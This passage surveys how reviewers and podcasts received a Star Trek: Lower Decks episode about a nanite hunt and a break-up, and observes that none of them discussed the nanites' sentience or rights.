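The Dr. Heimlich blogger also thinks the episode repairs something, but is happy for the romance to end. Some fans had complained that the show was writing out an LGBT+ couple. The blogger replies that queer people can break up too, that a breakup need not be tragic, and that they are still queer when single.

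The Ex Astris Scientia reviewer accepts that the break-up may have needed a resolution and sympathises with Jennifer, but finds it contrived that she would wait a year and then stage an awkward situation just to get Mariner to talk. That objection is reasonable, though a farce about two people avoiding a conversation needs both of them to be a little ridiculous. Lina Morgan seems undecided in her BoLS review. She writes early on that the story didn't really need resolving, and later that it was nice to get a proper break-up instead of a loose end.

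The complaint about old problems applies more strongly to the other plot, in which Boimler worries that Ransom sees him as expendable. Ex Astris Scientia calls this a throwback to the first season that wipes out much of his development, and says he learns nothing about himself or his superiors that he shouldn't already know. Ailur finds the fear odd and hopes it goes away.

Gizmodo agrees that the plot is a rehash but calls it "harmless fun", arguing that people don't improve in a straight line, so a more confident Boimler can still have bad days. Fangirlish's reviewer offers a simpler defence, saying that Boimler's reaction is not unreasonable. Jet Manhaver's warning and the fall off the cliff would worry a confident officer too. Ex Astris Scientia isn't persuaded, because the episode uses Manhaver's injury mostly as a gross joke.

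Only the same reviewer objects to what happens to Admiral Milius. Milius leaves Starfleet because it bores him, then hides in a jungle resort where nothing happens. When he comes back, he gets a mission he likes instead of the court martial he might have expected. Fangirlish is more sympathetic to him, since many people feel capable of more than their jobs allow, but points out that someone has to do the unglamorous work.

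### The jokes, and whether there was much else

Nearly every reviewer liked T'Lyn. Redshirts Always Die enjoyed her explanation for keeping a signed picture of Krog. She sees no logic in an autograph, so she will use it to "study handwriting". Fangirlish quoted her welcome to Tendi: "Despite the increase in cheering, your presence is a comfort." Even Ex Astris Scientia loved that she is a fan of Krog's and saves the day with his instrument.

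But that reviewer's favourite moment was the first appearance of the Gallamites, a species with transparent skulls that *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* had mentioned but never shown. One character wonders what a woman ever saw in her Gallamite boyfriend, and another answers, "Well, his brains."

The Dr. Heimlich blog compares Mariner's attempts to dodge the break-up to a sitcom with a studio audience. The blogger laughed hardest when Mariner stops to count the icosahedron's sides. Both the blogger and Telltale TV's reviewer think Boimler's scream is his best yet. The Telltale TV reviewer also praises the fast pace and admires how little effort Boimler's superiors put into their undercover names, "Zandy Billups" and "Zack Bransom".

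Morgan had fun too, but wanted more from an episode so close to the end of the series. She asks whether there is more to it than the nanite hunt and answers, "Not really." The season's first two episodes dealt with Tendi's return and the crew's doubles from another universe, and she calls this one an unnecessary amuse-bouche, a small bite before a meal. She ends with "where's the beef?", a 1980s advertising slogan.

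The Redshirts Always Die reviewer, by contrast, liked the change of pace, finding the opening episodes "rather dull" and this one much more fun, partly because it spends little time on parallel universes. Whether viewers liked the episode's lightness therefore depended on whether they were tired of the larger story or wanted it to move along.

The episode may seem thin partly because it is short. Ailur notes that the season's episodes run about twenty minutes without titles and credits, and wishes they were longer. This one includes a nanite hunt, a break-up, a missing admiral and a ship from another universe, which leaves little time to develop any of them.

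### What did reviewers make of the nanites?

Reviewers mostly treated the nanites as a reason for Mariner and Jennifer to be in the same place. Gizmodo calls the nanite plot "largely just a bit of set dressing for the drama", and Ailur calls them a McGuffin. The one-line summary on Jammer's Reviews omits the nanites and describes Mariner breaking up with Jennifer during "a mission" at a resort.

In discussing the final twist, reviewers were more interested in the tiny ship than in the nanites it controlled. Redshirts Always Die and Fangirlish explain its captain's joke about *Star Trek: Voyager*. The ship reminds Morgan of another *Voyager* episode, in which a godlike being turns the ship into a Christmas ornament. The Dr. Heimlich blog takes the tiny ship as a clue to the season's main story, whereas Telltale TV says the season doesn't have one yet.

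In her recap, Morgan calls the cluster sentient and then says the heroes destroy it. If she meant "sentient" literally, the episode would be a light comedy in which Starfleet officers kill a thinking being, so she is probably using the word as a stock science-fiction adjective.

Two writers gave the nanites whole articles. Britt, in Inverse, uses their return to discuss *Star Trek: The Next Generation* more than the nanites themselves. He argues that the episode "Evolution" quietly gave that series a fresh start, with new uniforms and Dr. Crusher back after a year away. He also sees the nanites' shared intelligence as a hint of the Borg story that ended the same season.

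Britt comes close to asking how people ought to treat nanites. He groups the 1989 colony with Wesley Crusher as characters whom others undervalue or misunderstand, and suggests that viewers take the nanites less seriously than other artificial minds because they are so small. But he doesn't ask whether the crew in *Lower Decks* make the same mistake with the nanites they are hunting, even though he suspects that those nanites come from the 1989 colony.

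In the Space.com explainer, Edwards calls the cluster "essentially pests" and, in the next sentence, a "sentient blob". He has just told the story of the 1989 colony, and it would be odd to describe beings like that colony's nanites in both ways, but he doesn't comment on this.

Edwards's hardest question about nanites is why Starfleet keeps using them when they go wrong so often. He groups it with the franchise's other unanswerable mysteries, such as whether anyone should trust a holodeck, a room that generates lifelike simulations and regularly endangers the people inside. His question is about the safety of people near the nanites, and he doesn't ask whether using the nanites might be unfair to them.

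Gizmodo's *Star Trek: Lower Decks' Final Season Is Going Out Strong*, a review of the season's first five episodes, also treats the nanites as a hazard. It lists "the perils of alien grey goo" among the classic *Star Trek* ideas the season plays with, almost certainly referring to this episode. "Grey goo" is an old name for an imagined disaster in which self-copying robots eat everything around them, and no one considers what the robots might want.

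None of these reviews or articles discusses whether the cluster has rights, or whether anyone should have sought its consent. The reviewers do raise other moral points, even though the episode is a twenty-minute comedy. Fangirlish draws a lesson about dull work from the admiral, the Dr. Heimlich blog discusses how fiction treats queer couples, and Gizmodo praises the season's message about talking openly. The Dr. Heimlich blogger also weighs the comedy against "Star Trek morality", and finds the serious part of the episode in the break-up. The reviewers' silence about the cluster therefore suggests that they did not see the nanites as characters whom anyone could wrong.

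The podcasts' published descriptions have a similar emphasis. The Secrets of Star Trek's *The Best Exotic Nanite Hotel (Lower Decks)* (2024) lists Boimler's development, "passive-aggressive breakups" and the rifts between universes as its topics. One of its three hosts is a priest, so a discussion of what counts as a person would have fit naturally there. The notes for It's Got Star Trek list one host's extended views on chicken tenders but don't mention the minds of nanites. Either podcast may still have discussed the subject, since hosts don't always keep to their notes, and the It's Got Star Trek episode runs for more than an hour and a half.

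Keith DeCandido, who had objected to the hasty farewell to the nanites in "Evolution", titled his Reactor review of the 2024 episode "Breaking Up is Hard to Do", referring to Mariner and Jennifer. A Reactor listing shows 34 comments on the review, the fewest of the season's eight reviews listed there, and 61 on the next week's. Comment counts are a poor measure of quality, though, since "Starbase 80?!", an episode he considers terrible, drew 40.

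In his season overview for Reactor, *The Good, the Bad, and the Cross-References* (2025), DeCandido discusses eight of the ten episodes by name, but not this one. He praises the innocent explanation for the season's rifts, and this episode has a small version of the same twist. He also credits the series with remembering that people in *Star Trek* solve problems "by compassion, by talking, by being nice to each other". That description fits how the crew treat the stranded ship better than how they treat the cluster.

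About a dozen web searches found no writing on AI safety or AI ethics that cites the episode, and no review from the fan news sites TrekMovie or TrekCore. The searches did not cover research archives or AI discussion forums, where someone may well have mentioned it in passing. But a writer who wanted a *Star Trek* story about the rights of tiny robots would have little reason to choose this one over "Evolution", where the characters openly argue about those rights.
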